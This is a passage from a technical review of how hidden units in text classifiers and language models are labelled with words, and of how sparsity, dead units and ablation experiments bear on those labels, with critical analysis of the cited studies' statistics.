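Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, went a step further by giving units names and testing the names on new sentences. They trained an LSTM on AG News, a collection of 120,000 training articles and 7,600 test articles. The articles are evenly divided between world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier was 90% accurate. They examined the 64 rectified units in its last dense layer as follows:

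1. Run the test articles through the classifier and find each unit's maximum activation.
2. Put the articles that reach at least 80% of this maximum in the unit's positive set, and those at or below 20% in its negative set.
3. Rank the words of the positive set by TF-IDF and drop those that are also common in the negative set.
4. Match the remaining words to nouns in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and use these nouns as the unit's label.
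5. Have GPT-4 write 20 sentences that contain the label's concepts (target sentences) and 20 that do not.

Eleven units dropped out because they never activated or because none of their words led to a WordNet noun. For each of the other 53, the sentences were split into two tests, each with ten target and ten non-target sentences. A unit passed a test if at least eight of the ten target sentences pushed its activation above 80% of the maximum. Das and colleagues state that 31 units passed the first test, although their full table lists 32. Of these, 25 also passed the second. The difference between target and non-target activations was statistically significant for 23 of the 25. The other two were both labelled "company, institution".

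These are good results for automatically generated labels. In the second test, only 10% to 40% of the non-target sentences activated the units that passed. The standard was also strict for such small samples. A unit that responds to 80% of target sentences in the long run has only a 68% chance of passing a test with ten of them, so some of the units that failed may have had accurate labels.

However, GPT-4 had to include the label's concepts in the target sentences, so the sentences for the Iraq units presumably mention Iraq, Baghdad or Gaza. For labels like these, the test mainly confirms the activation claim on new texts. Testing the concept claim would require sentences about Middle East conflict that avoid all three names.

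The WordNet step also produced some odd labels. Two units got "oil, lipid, monetary_value", presumably because they responded to articles about oil prices and WordNet classes oil as a kind of fat. Both passed the first test but failed the second. Another label contains "rest_day", which probably comes from "Saturday" or "Sunday" in match reports. Because labels can contain only nouns, a unit that responds to "not" or "killed" can't get an accurate one.

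### The repeated z-score

The significance test that Das and colleagues used, the Mann-Whitney test, compares every target sentence with every non-target sentence. With ten of each, there are 100 pairs. The statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which the non-target sentence produced the higher activation, and it would be around 50 if the label had nothing to do with the unit. Converted to a z-score, it is

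$$z = \frac{U - n_1 n_2/2}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2 (n_1 + n_2 + 1)/12}}.$$

If all ten target sentences score higher than all ten non-target sentences, $U$ is 0 and $z$ is $-50/\sqrt{175}$, or −3.7796. This is the most extreme $z$ possible without ties, and it appears in 20 of the 25 rows of the results.

The percentages in most of those rows rule out complete separation between target and non-target sentences. For Unit 1, whose label is about Iraq and Gaza, eight of the ten target sentences and one of the ten non-target sentences exceeded the threshold. That non-target sentence therefore scored higher than the two target sentences below the threshold, so $U$ is at least 2 and $z$ can't be more extreme than −3.63. Since at least one non-target sentence exceeded the threshold in every row, complete separation requires all ten target sentences to exceed it too. Only five of the 20 rows meet this condition.

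The numbers would be compatible if the non-target percentages counted activations above some lower threshold, but Das and colleagues describe the same threshold for both columns. The main result probably holds either way, because Fisher's exact test, which needs only the percentages, gives a p-value below 0.05 for 21 of the 25 units. But Das and colleagues calculated significance only for units that had already responded to at least eight target sentences in the second test, which makes low p-values more likely. The z-scores should not count as evidence beyond the percentages.

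### Names for units and names for classes

Seven of the 25 units have the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad", with the words in varying order. Another seven have labels about sport, such as "activity, league, association". Eight have labels about technology or space, and the remaining three share the label "company, institution". The 25 units have only 11 different labels, and each label fits one of the classifier's four classes.

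One explanation is that many of these units respond to a whole class. The articles in AG News date from around 2004, when the war in Iraq was a leading story. A unit that fires on all world news would have many articles about Iraq in its positive set and mostly articles from the other classes in its negative set. "Iraq" and "Baghdad" would then get high TF-IDF scores and pass the filter, even if the unit responded just as strongly to an election in Indonesia.

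The GPT-4 sentences can't show whether the unit has learned Middle East conflict or world news in general, because either kind of unit would respond to sentences about Baghdad. Better tests are world news unrelated to the Middle East, such as an election elsewhere, and articles from other classes that mention the region, such as a report on Iraq's football team. A unit for world news should respond to the election but not the football report, while a unit for Middle East conflict should not respond to the election.

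The choice of measure makes this problem worse. The Mann-Whitney test is closely related to AUC, the share of pairs in which the text that fits the name produces the higher activation. Suppose a unit fires with equal strength on every world article and on nothing else. World news makes up 25% of the corpus, and articles about Iraq and Gaza make up 5%, all of them world news. Three possible names for the unit would score as follows, if ties count as half:

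| Name | Share of fitting texts that activate the unit | Share of activating texts that fit | Overlap score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Gaza | 100% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| World news | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| World or business news | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first percentage can't rule out a name that is too narrow, and the second can't rule out one that is too broad. The overlap score, here computed over texts instead of words, clearly favours the correct name. AUC barely penalises "Iraq and Gaza", because the other world articles are a small part of the 95% of texts that don't fit that name. If the non-target sentences contained no world news, the AUC for "Iraq and Gaza" would be 1.

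*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this reasoning into two checks. Both start from a correct name for a unit and a record of which inputs fit it. One check removes half of those labels at random, and the other adds extra ones. A reliable measure's score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures tested passed: the overlap score, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC and the difference between mean activations failed. Passing is necessary but does not guarantee that a measure is reliable.

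Oikarinen and colleagues also criticise evaluations that use only a unit's most activating inputs, because such evaluations can't reject names that are too broad. Mondal and colleagues avoided this problem only by dropping broad topics such as "Positive". For ten units, they checked the remaining names against topics that ChatGPT had assigned to each unit's most activating reviews. When they gave each unit two names, 75% of the names were correct, and the names covered half of ChatGPT's topics. But the check used only reviews from the top 1% of activations, so a unit could count as correctly named "Battery" even if it didn't activate on most reviews about batteries.

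### Logical formulas instead of lists

A word list can't show that a unit responds to one word only when another is missing. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore described units with logical formulas. They studied a natural language inference model, which reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The units they described come from a dense layer of 1,024 rectified units just before the output.

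The formulas combine simple conditions with AND, OR and NOT. A condition can be that the premise or the hypothesis contains a certain word from the 2,000 most common, that one of them contains a certain part of speech, or that the two sentences share more than a certain proportion of their words. Another operator, NEIGHBORS, replaces a word with the five words whose embeddings are most similar to its own.

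For each unit, the search first scores each condition on its own by its overlap with the unit's firings on 10,000 sentence pairs. It keeps the ten best, adds one condition to each, scores the results and repeats this until the combinations reach a maximum length. Mu and Andreas left out units that fired on fewer than 500 of the pairs.

The formula for unit 15 holds when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" and the premise does not contain "sits". The unit's class weights fit this description, at 0.086 for contradiction, −0.059 for neutral and −0.083 for entailment. In one pair, the premise describes a man jumping over another man, the hypothesis describes two men sitting down to watch a game, and the unit's activation is 27.64. This adds 0.169 × 27.64, or 4.67, to the difference between the contradiction and entailment scores. Other things being equal, that multiplies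 the odds of contradiction over entailment by more than 100.

The unit relies on a shortcut instead of reasoning about the two scenes. People who wrote contradictory hypotheses for the dataset often described someone sitting, eating or sleeping, and the unit detects those words. The class weights and the condition on the premise reveal this shortcut, whereas a plain list of "sitting, eating, sleeping" might suggest a unit for everyday activities.

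Longer formulas also reduce the problem of repeated labels. With one condition per formula, only 39% of the formulas belonged to just one unit, and 17 units shared the formula "the premise contains a singular noun". With up to five conditions, 96% were unique. The seven Iraq units in the news classifier could therefore differ in ways that three nouns can't express. But longer formulas are also more likely to differ by chance, because an added condition only has to slightly improve the overlap on the pairs used in the search. Correlating the seven units' activations across articles would be a better test of whether they are duplicates.

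A high overlap score doesn't guarantee a meaningful description either. Unit 473 scored 0.586, compared with 0.239 for unit 15. Its formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". This is probably the case for nearly every pair in the dataset, so any unit that fires on more than half of the pairs will overlap well with the formula. Mu and Andreas call this unit's function unclear. Comparing each score with the score of an always-true formula would expose such cases.

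Mu and Andreas found that the model tended to be less accurate when units with clearer descriptions were active. Its accuracy on the pairs that activated a unit had a correlation of −0.60 with the unit's overlap score for formulas with up to three conditions. They suggest that a unit with a simple word-based description relies on a superficial cue, since simple rules are not enough to solve the task. In an image classifier, where the conditions were objects and scenes relevant to the task, the correlation was positive (0.31). A clear word list can therefore be a sign of a flaw in the model, especially in tasks that require more than spotting words.

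### From a description to its effect on the classifier

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to write sentences that fool the model. Unit 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its weights favour contradiction. In one pair, the premise is that three women are preparing a meal, and the hypothesis is that the ladies are cooking. The model correctly labelled this pair as entailment. When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct label became neutral, since the premise does not establish whether anyone else is cooking, but the model switched to contradiction.

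Predicting an error from a description is much more convincing than finding a description that fits past activations. But adding "nobody" changes the input to the whole network, and other units may respond to the word too. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as proof of causation.

Testing whether the network uses a unit requires changing that unit alone. Huang and colleagues do this by recording a unit's activation on one text and inserting that value while the network processes another. For unit 39, a researcher could give the network the sentence with "nobody" but hold the unit at its value for the original sentence. If the prediction returned to entailment, the unit would be responsible for the error. If it stayed at contradiction, other units would be passing on the same cue.

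### Ratings of word clouds and ablation

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested the use claim for word clouds by switching off units in convolutional classifiers with 30 filters. Ten crowd workers rated each cloud. For restaurant reviews, they chose one of five answers from "mostly conveys positive sentiment" to "mostly conveys negative sentiment". An answer scored 2 if it fully matched the class that the unit's weights favoured and −2 if it was the exact opposite. The researchers sorted the units by average score, switched off ten at a time and retrained the output layer. They also did this for Amazon reviews from four product categories, and for bidirectional LSTMs with 30 units. The F1 scores are averages over three training runs:

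| Units switched off | Convolutional, restaurants | Convolutional, products | LSTM, restaurants | LSTM, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Ten best-rated | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Ten worst-rated | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |

For the convolutional networks, the ratings put the three groups in the right order on both tasks, so people can evidently tell from an n-gram cloud whether a filter is useful. For the LSTMs, the ratings did not order the groups correctly on restaurant reviews. They did on product reviews, but the best-rated and middle groups differed by only 0.005, less than the variation between training runs. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the LSTM clouds do not describe the units accurately. The effects may also be weak because the LSTMs' units carried much of the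 same information and could replace one another.

Workers only had to say which class a word cloud suggested, so their ratings support statements such as "this unit counts towards positive reviews" but not more specific ones such as "this unit detects praise for the food". The study also doesn't compare the ratings with a ranking of the units by the size of their class weights, which might predict the effect of ablation just as well without anyone looking at the words.

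### Using the clouds to repair a classifier

In a more demanding test, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the clouds to remove gender bias. One classifier read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. Most of the surgeons in the training data were men and most of the nurses were women, so such classifiers often mislabel female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers measured the bias by how far the error rates for men and women depart from the overall rate:

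$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in \{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|.$$

FPR is the false positive rate, which for this task is the share of surgeons that the classifier labels as nurses. If the FPR were 5% overall, 2% for men and 27% for women, the FPED would be 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.25. FNED is the same sum for the false negative rate, the share of nurses that the classifier labels as surgeons.

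Workers judged whether each word cloud suggested a surgeon, a nurse or either, and were told not to treat gendered words as evidence. The researchers switched off every unit whose majority answer disagreed with its class weights. They did the same for an abuse classifier that tended to flag harmless posts about women. In both tasks they then tried a stricter rule, under which one annotator switched off every unit with gendered words among its prominent n-grams.

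| Task and rule | Units switched off (of 30) | FPED | FNED | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Surgeon or nurse, workers' votes | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Surgeon or nurse, strict rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive posts, workers' votes | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive posts, strict rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

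For the biographies, the workers' votes reduced the FPED by about a third and the FNED by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. For abusive posts, the same procedure increased the FPED. The unit numbers are averages over three training runs.

The failure came from clouds that people read correctly. Some filters in the abuse classifier selected n-grams such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and mention women. Workers judged these clouds to be about abuse, which matched the class weights, so the units stayed on. The use claim includes whether such a unit treats "terrible" or "girls" as evidence of abuse, and the cloud doesn't show this. Retraining the output layer may then have given the remaining gendered units more weight, which would explain why the bias grew. The biography classifier had similar mixed units, for n-grams such as "his surgical expertise", and the strict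 rule reduced its bias further.

The position scores of Jacovi and colleagues could have shown which word contributes most of such a filter's activation. If it were "girls", the filter would be a clear candidate for removal, but if it were "terrible", switching off the filter would discard a useful cue. Losing such cues may be why the strict rule reduced the abuse classifier's F1 score from 0.783 to 0.743.

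The classifiers that separate atheist from Christian newsgroup posts provide better evidence that word clouds can support the use claim. Their clouds contained personal names, which would be useless on other texts. The workers' votes switched off 14.33 of 30 units on average. F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the two subjects. These opposite changes fit what the clouds suggested, that the classifiers had relied on names that help only within the newsgroups. A drop on the newsgroup posts alone would have shown only that the units mattered.

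The effect was smaller for a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews. Workers rejected six units, including one that responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but are not praise. F1 on clothing reviews fell from 0.862 to 0.856, but the average over reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants improved.

Neither the bias experiments nor the experiments on new kinds of text include a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen units and retrains the output layer. Having fewer units could by itself make a classifier rely less on the quirks of its training data. The increase in bias for abusive posts suggests that removing units does not always help, but this control would show how much of the improvement in the other tasks came from people reading the words.

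## How few units carry the words

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues could switch off ten of a classifier's 30 units without lowering its F1 score on restaurant reviews. If a classifier relies on only a few units, a reader needs to read only a few word lists. Researchers call such networks sparse, but they use the word for at least four different properties.

### Four properties called sparsity

Suppose three units have these activations for three words:

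| Unit | awful | dull | great |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With a firing threshold of 0.5, the four properties come out as follows:

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few units active per word | Number of units that fire on the word | 2 for "awful" and "dull", 1 for "great" |
| Few words per unit | Number of words in the unit's row | 2 for A and B, 1 for C |
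| Few units holding most of the activation | Concentration, χ | 0.64 for "awful", 0.83 for "great" |
| Empty or dead units | Share of units with no words, or with no activation on the corpus | None |

Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, measure concentration by dividing two ways of computing the size of an activation vector:

$$\chi(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}{\sum_j |v_j|}.$$

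This measure is 1 if a single unit holds all the activation and $1/\sqrt{n}$ if all $n$ units are equally strong. The value for "awful" is 0.64, close to the three-unit minimum of 0.58, so the response is spread fairly evenly. Values from layers of different sizes are not comparable, because the minimum for 200 units is only 0.07.

A plain count of the words that activate a unit is sensitive to stray firings. Voita and colleagues instead count the fewest tokens needed to account for 95% of a unit's firings. If a unit fires 96 times on "refund" and once on each of four other words, the plain count is 5, but the 95% measure is 1.

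A dead unit never activates on any text in the corpus, so it is empty under any sensible credit rule. Depending on the rule, a unit that is active all the time can also be empty. Exact zeros are common only in units with a rectifier. An LSTM unit almost never outputs exactly zero, so a study of LSTMs can find many empty units and no dead ones.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if each of 30,000 words activates only ten of 1,000 units, the average unit still responds to 300 words.

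### How TX-Ray credits words to units

TX-Ray, which credits each word only to its most active unit, has produced some of the most striking figures on empty units. Rethmeier and colleagues first trained an LSTM with 1,500 units to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. At each occurrence $i$ of a word, TX-Ray finds the unit with the highest activation,

$$j^*(i) = \arg\max_j a_j(i),$$

and credits the occurrence to that unit alone. Occurrences of the same word can go to different units, because the activations also depend on the preceding text. Let $\mu_{jw}$ be unit $j$'s mean activation over the occurrences of word $w$ that TX-Ray credits to it. The unit's preference distribution is

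$$P_j(w) = \frac{\mu_{jw}}{\sum_{w'} \mu_{jw'}},$$

and its length $l_j$ is the number of different words in the distribution. An empty unit has a length of zero. In the example, unit A gets "awful" with a share of 0.90/1.70, or 0.53, and "dull" with 0.47.

These shares don't reflect how often a unit gets a word. A word with a single credit at 0.9 has the same share as a word with 500 credits that average 0.9.

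To measure how much a unit changes between two stages of training, Rethmeier and colleagues compare its distributions $p$ and $q$ using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{q_w}\right)^2}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. If a unit's words change from "great" and "dull" to "great" and "war", each with a share of one half, the distance is 0.71. The distance has no meaningful value when either distribution is empty, so it applies only to units with words at both stages.

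During training on Wikipedia, 544 units had words after both the 1st and the 48th pass through the data, and 1,335 had words after both the 48th and the 49th. The distances between the lists were on average 99.92% smaller for the second pair of passes than for the first, so the lists had almost stopped changing. The average length of the lists being compared fell from 945 words after the 1st pass to 525 after the 48th. Apparently, words were being credited to more units while each unit's list became shorter.

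### Word lists before and after fine-tuning

Rethmeier and colleagues then ran the trained network, unchanged, on IMDB film reviews. Words activated 1,323 of the 1,500 units on both Wikipedia and IMDB. Unit 1360 responded to "no" in both corpora and also to "but" in the reviews, which could help detect criticism.

Next, they added an output layer and fine-tuned the network to classify the reviews as positive or negative, keeping the embeddings fixed. They aimed for an F1 score of only about 80%, to see what a moderate amount of fine-tuning does. Only 675 units had words on IMDB both before and after fine-tuning, while another 85 gained words and 740 had none afterward.

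Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the network stop using nearly half of its units. However, up to 92 of the 740 empty units may have been empty before fine-tuning. At least 1,323 units had words on IMDB before fine-tuning and 675 of them kept some, so at least 648 lost all their words.

Whether the average word list grew or shrank depends on which units are counted. Among the 675 units with words at both stages, it grew by 4.62%. Across all 1,500 units, it shrank by 42.53%, because each newly empty unit counts as a list of length zero. The surviving lists were no more specialised in vocabulary, although they covered about a third fewer parts of speech. Unit 877, for example, went from nine words, several about war, to 15 words that include film terms.

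These are the three strongest and three weakest of the 85 units that gained words, without stop words:

| Unit | Total credited activation | Top words | Words in list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,307.42 | great, james, superb, famous | 141 |
| 1210 | 501.97 | original, overall, good, real | 161 |
| 125 | 299.12 | more, two, best, one | 77 |
| 1289 | 7.92 | terrific, dull, essential, celia | 14 |
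| 372 | 4.18 | walter | 1 |
| 688 | 0.48 | archer | 1 |

Sentiment words appear in several lists, as expected after training on sentiment. But "terrific" and "dull" are both in the list for unit 1289, so the list alone doesn't show which class the unit supports. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that the "walter" unit may detect reviews of *Breaking Bad* and the "archer" unit reviews of an animated series of that name. This is a lot to infer from one word, especially since Walter is a common first name. An LSTM activation can't exceed 1, so the 0.48 for "archer" could come from a single occurrence.

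### Switching off the empty units

To find out whether the lists indicate which units matter, Rethmeier and colleagues removed four sets of units from the fine-tuned network. The F1 changes are relative, so a fall from 80 to 77 would be −3.75%:

| Units removed | Number | Share of credited activation | Training F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 740 | 0% | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| Least used | 20 | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0.00% |
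| Most used | 20 | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| Gained words in fine-tuning | 85 | 3.006% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

Most surprisingly, removing half of the network improved it. Rethmeier and colleagues attribute this to less noise and better generalisation. But F1 rose more on the training reviews than on the test reviews, so better generalisation can't be the whole explanation. Removing half the inputs to the output layer also shifts the total that the layer converts into a probability. This can change the balance between false alarms and misses, which may have helped a network that was deliberately stopped at 80%.

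Each of the 20 least-used units had only one word in its list. Rethmeier and colleagues believe that these units were overfitted, because removing them lowered F1 only on the training reviews. For the 85 units that gained words, they suggest that the network had not duplicated what it learned in fine-tuning, whereas it had duplicated what it learned from Wikipedia in other units. This would explain why removing the 85 units lowered test F1 more than removing the 20 most-used units, but the set was also more than four times as large. Per unit removed, test F1 fell more for the most-used set, by 0.07% against 0.05%.

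The experiment has no control that removes randomly chosen units, and the table gives one figure per removal, with no repeated training runs. Three of the removals lowered training F1 by 3.7% to 5.0%, although the removed units accounted for anywhere from 0.004% to 83% of the credited activation, so removing any 20 units might have had a similar effect.

Sajjad and colleagues say the usual standard for such tests is that removing the selected units should do more damage than removing random ones. They also report a study of pre-trained language models that found that 85% of the units were redundant, and that at least 92% could be removed when a new classifier used the rest as its input. With that much redundancy, removing 740 random units might also do little harm.

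### How the credit rule creates empty units

In the three-unit example, TX-Ray's rule assigns no words to unit B, because unit A has a slightly higher activation for both "awful" (0.90 against 0.89) and "dull". A threshold of 0.5 would give both units the same two words.

If fine-tuning raises unit B's activations by 0.02 and changes nothing else, unit B takes over both words and unit A becomes empty. TX-Ray would then count unit A as avoided and unit B as gained, even though both respond to the words almost exactly as before. Near-ties like this may be common in an LSTM, because activations can't exceed 1 and so strong ones are close together.

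A few very active units can have the same effect on a larger scale. If fine-tuning pushes the activations of 20 units close to 1 on most words, hundreds of other units can lose their word lists without changing. The fine-tuned network fits this pattern, since 20 units accounted for 83% of the credited activation. We can't tell from Rethmeier and colleagues' counts how many of the 740 units actually became less active. To find out, they could have correlated each unit's activations before and after fine-tuning, or rescaled every unit to the same average and spread before looking for the most active one.

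An empty unit can still affect the prediction, because the output layer uses every unit's activation, not just the highest. If units A and B have equal class weights for "negative", unit B supplies almost half of their combined evidence from "awful" (0.89 of 1.79). Strongly negative activations also matter, but TX-Ray never counts them when any unit has a positive activation. Removing the 740 units changed F1, so they must have contributed to the predictions.

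A master's thesis by one of TX-Ray's developers gives stronger evidence. Saxena (2020), in *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, illustrates the rule with invented activations for seven units processing "What is your name?". Unit 7 reaches 0.963 at "your", but unit 1 gets the word because it reaches 0.985. Unit 7 gets no words, and Saxena calls it dead. But when Saxena sums each unit's activations, unit 7 ranks second of the seven.

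Saxena then trained a real translation network with 512 units to translate English into German, French and Spanish in turn, and removed such "dead" units by setting their weights to zero before each new stage of training. This lowered the German BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.213 to 0.054. The French and Spanish scores also fell by more than 60%. Removing the 51 units with the highest summed activations lowered the German score less, to 0.110, but lowered the Spanish score more.

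Saxena had expected an improvement like the one on IMDB, and argues that choosing among thousands of words requires more of the network than choosing between two classes. That may be true, but the simpler explanation is that many of the "dead" units were active and useful. This experiment also has no random control, and there may have been more "dead" units than the 51 in the comparison.

A credit rule can avoid these problems by measuring a unit's effect instead of its rank. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a unit as activated by a text $x$ if removing it changes the model's output vector by at least a fixed amount σ:

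$$\|M(x) - M_{-j}(x)\|_2 \ge \sigma,$$

where $M_{-j}$ is the model without unit $j$. Under this rule, units A and B would both count for "awful" if removing either one made enough of a difference. The rule can still miss a unit when others compensate for its loss. It is also expensive in a large model, which would have to process every text again for every unit. For the last layer of a classifier it costs almost nothing, because each unit's effect follows directly from its activation and class weights.

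### Frequent words and concentrated activations

Saphra and Lopez computed χ from the full activation vectors, without using credit rules. They trained a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer to predict the next word on 227 million words of Wikipedia. Activations were more concentrated for frequent input words than for rare ones, meaning that a frequent word tends to activate a few units much more strongly than the rest.

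This suggests that TX-Ray's rule discards more information about rare words than about common ones. The most active unit may account for a fair share of the response to a common word but be only slightly ahead of many others for a rare word, so chance partly determines which unit a rare word is assigned to. Rare words make up most of a vocabulary, so this could affect a large part of the unit-word table.

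Saphra and Lopez looked at gradients for the words the network had to predict. These gradients measure how sensitive the prediction error is to each unit. They were more concentrated for frequent words, and increasingly so as training went on. They were also more concentrated for function words such as "the" and "of" than for content words, even when both were about equally frequent. One possible explanation is that a few specialised units handle the most common words.

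Sajjad and colleagues report similar findings from translation models, where articles and the names of months depended on few units and nouns depended on many. The number of units also varies between models. A single feature of grammar, such as tense or grammatical number, took two units in fastText, which gives each word a fixed embedding, but up to 35 in BERT. A list of the top words for one BERT unit could therefore show only a small part of how the model represents such a feature.

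### Dead units in language models

Because the OPT language models have rectified units, Voita and colleagues could look for strictly dead units, which they defined as those that never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens. The sample was varied and included encyclopaedia articles, court opinions and computer code. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the units were dead in some layers, all of them in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead units, and their other units fired less often.

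Voita and colleagues suggest that the early layers deal mostly with single words and short phrases. These are few enough that a large model can dedicate units to some of them and still have units left for other uses. The largest model had 5,351 units that detect a single token or a small group of tokens. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000, so anyone looking at only one layer would miss most of them.

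A clean word list can still mislead readers about what a token detector does. When the unit fires, it adds a vector to the model's representation of the text, and for over 80% of the token detectors this vector pointed away from the detected token. The unit that detects "school" thus helps remove "school" from the representation and make room for the next word.

The OPT model with 350 million parameters did not fit the pattern. It had no dead units, and its units did not specialise in a few tokens. It rescales activations after each block of the network, whereas the other models do so before. Such a technical detail can therefore greatly affect how many units have short word lists.

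The training algorithm may be another cause. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with Muon, an algorithm for updating a network's weights. They found that units with small gradients can keep receiving small updates, so these units learn slowly and eventually contribute almost nothing. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, they classified about 5,630 of 524,288 units (1.1%) as dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. In another model, they classified 28.6% of the first layer's units as dead.

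Their definition of a dead unit is looser than Voita and colleagues', because the units in these models rarely output exactly zero. A unit counts as dead if its average activation is below 5% of the layer's median and its training updates would be less than 1% of the average size. About 99.8% of the dead units in each model were dead on every dataset tested, including web text, mathematics and code. This makes it unlikely that they activate only on some rare kind of text, a possibility that Voita and colleagues had left open for OPT.

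Dewulf and colleagues confirm that dead units are concentrated in early layers, but they weaken the idea that this is because those layers need fewer units. When they evened out the size of the updates in their own models, the dead units disappeared and performance improved. OPT is older than Muon, so its dead units must have a different cause, but the number of dead units in a network is evidently not a reliable measure of how many units its task requires.

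The same is true of sparse autoencoders, where Bouchacourt and Brison cut the share of dead features from 29% to 0.4% by adding one term to the training objective.

### How many units a word needs

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) counted the active units per token in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and rectified units. An average token activated 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer, or 16%. When they trained the same model with a small penalty on the sum of the activations, the average fell below 30 units, or about 0.5%, while accuracy on seven reasoning tasks hardly changed (46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty).

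So most of the 911 responses were not necessary for the task, at least in a model that learns to do without them. A unit-word table for the original model would contain about 30 times as many entries above zero as one for the sparser model, though the two perform equally well. With the same penalty, the number of units used per token fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion. This agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that larger models are sparser.

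The number of active units varied widely between tokens. Within a layer, the highest count for a token was often more than ten times the average. Among common tokens, parts of web addresses such as "doi" and "gov" and parts of contractions such as "doesn" activated the fewest units, presumably because the next token is easy to predict. "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. The first tokens of a text also activated many more units than later ones, so a word that often opens a document may appear in more lists for that reason alone.

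The first two layers were the least active, as Voita and colleagues' results would suggest. Activity then peaked within the first half of the network, whereas in OPT the first half was the sparse part.

Most current language models have smooth activation functions, which produce many small values but few exact zeros. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore keep just enough of the strongest activations to make up a fraction $p$ of the total and set the rest to zero. For "awful" in the three-unit example, a $p$ of 0.8 keeps units A and B and removes C. Szatkowski and colleagues define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model retains at least 99% of its performance. Critical sparsity tended to increase with model size across three model families, again in line with the results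 for OPT.

Critical sparsity also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, it ranged from 51% on a test of pronoun resolution to 83% on questions about everyday physical situations. Researchers therefore can't use a figure for language modelling to determine how many units a sentiment classifier needs. The method needs no further training, though, so it would be easy to apply to the classifier itself.

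In extreme cases, a model can depend on just a few units. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three of the more than 1.1 billion units in a 72-billion-parameter model increased its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The study found similarly small sets of critical units across 21 models. Masking these units ruined performance on every kind of task tested, so they probably support the processing of all text rather than store particular words. Listing the words that activate them would therefore do little to explain why they matter.

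## What word counts leave out

Every entry in a unit-word table can be correct and the table can still give a poor account of the classifier.

### Word order

"Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words, once each. Any formula that predicts the classifier's output from word counts and a table's entries for single words will therefore make the same prediction for both phrases. If the classifier calls one phrase positive and the other negative, at least one of the predictions is wrong. A larger corpus would make the entries more precise, but the two phrases would still share them.

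The classifier itself may handle the phrases correctly. A convolutional filter two words wide can respond to "not good" but not to "not bad", and recurrent networks and transformers also use word order. The table loses this information when the researcher averages a unit's responses over all the contexts in which a word appears.

The usual remedy is to give n-grams their own columns. Two-word sequences are enough to separate the phrases, because only one of them contains "not bad". But "the food was good and the service was bad" contains exactly the same two-word sequences as "the service was good and the food was bad". Three-word sequences separate these sentences, because only one contains "food was good". However, they can't separate "I thought the food was really good but I thought the service was really bad" from the same sentence with "food" and "service" swapped.

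Each word added to a sequence also makes the table much larger. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 900 million two-word sequences and 27 trillion three-word sequences. Most never occur, so storage is manageable, but most that do occur appear only once or twice, which makes the problem of rare words much worse. A corpus may contain "refund" often enough to measure a firing rate, but "want a refund" only twice.

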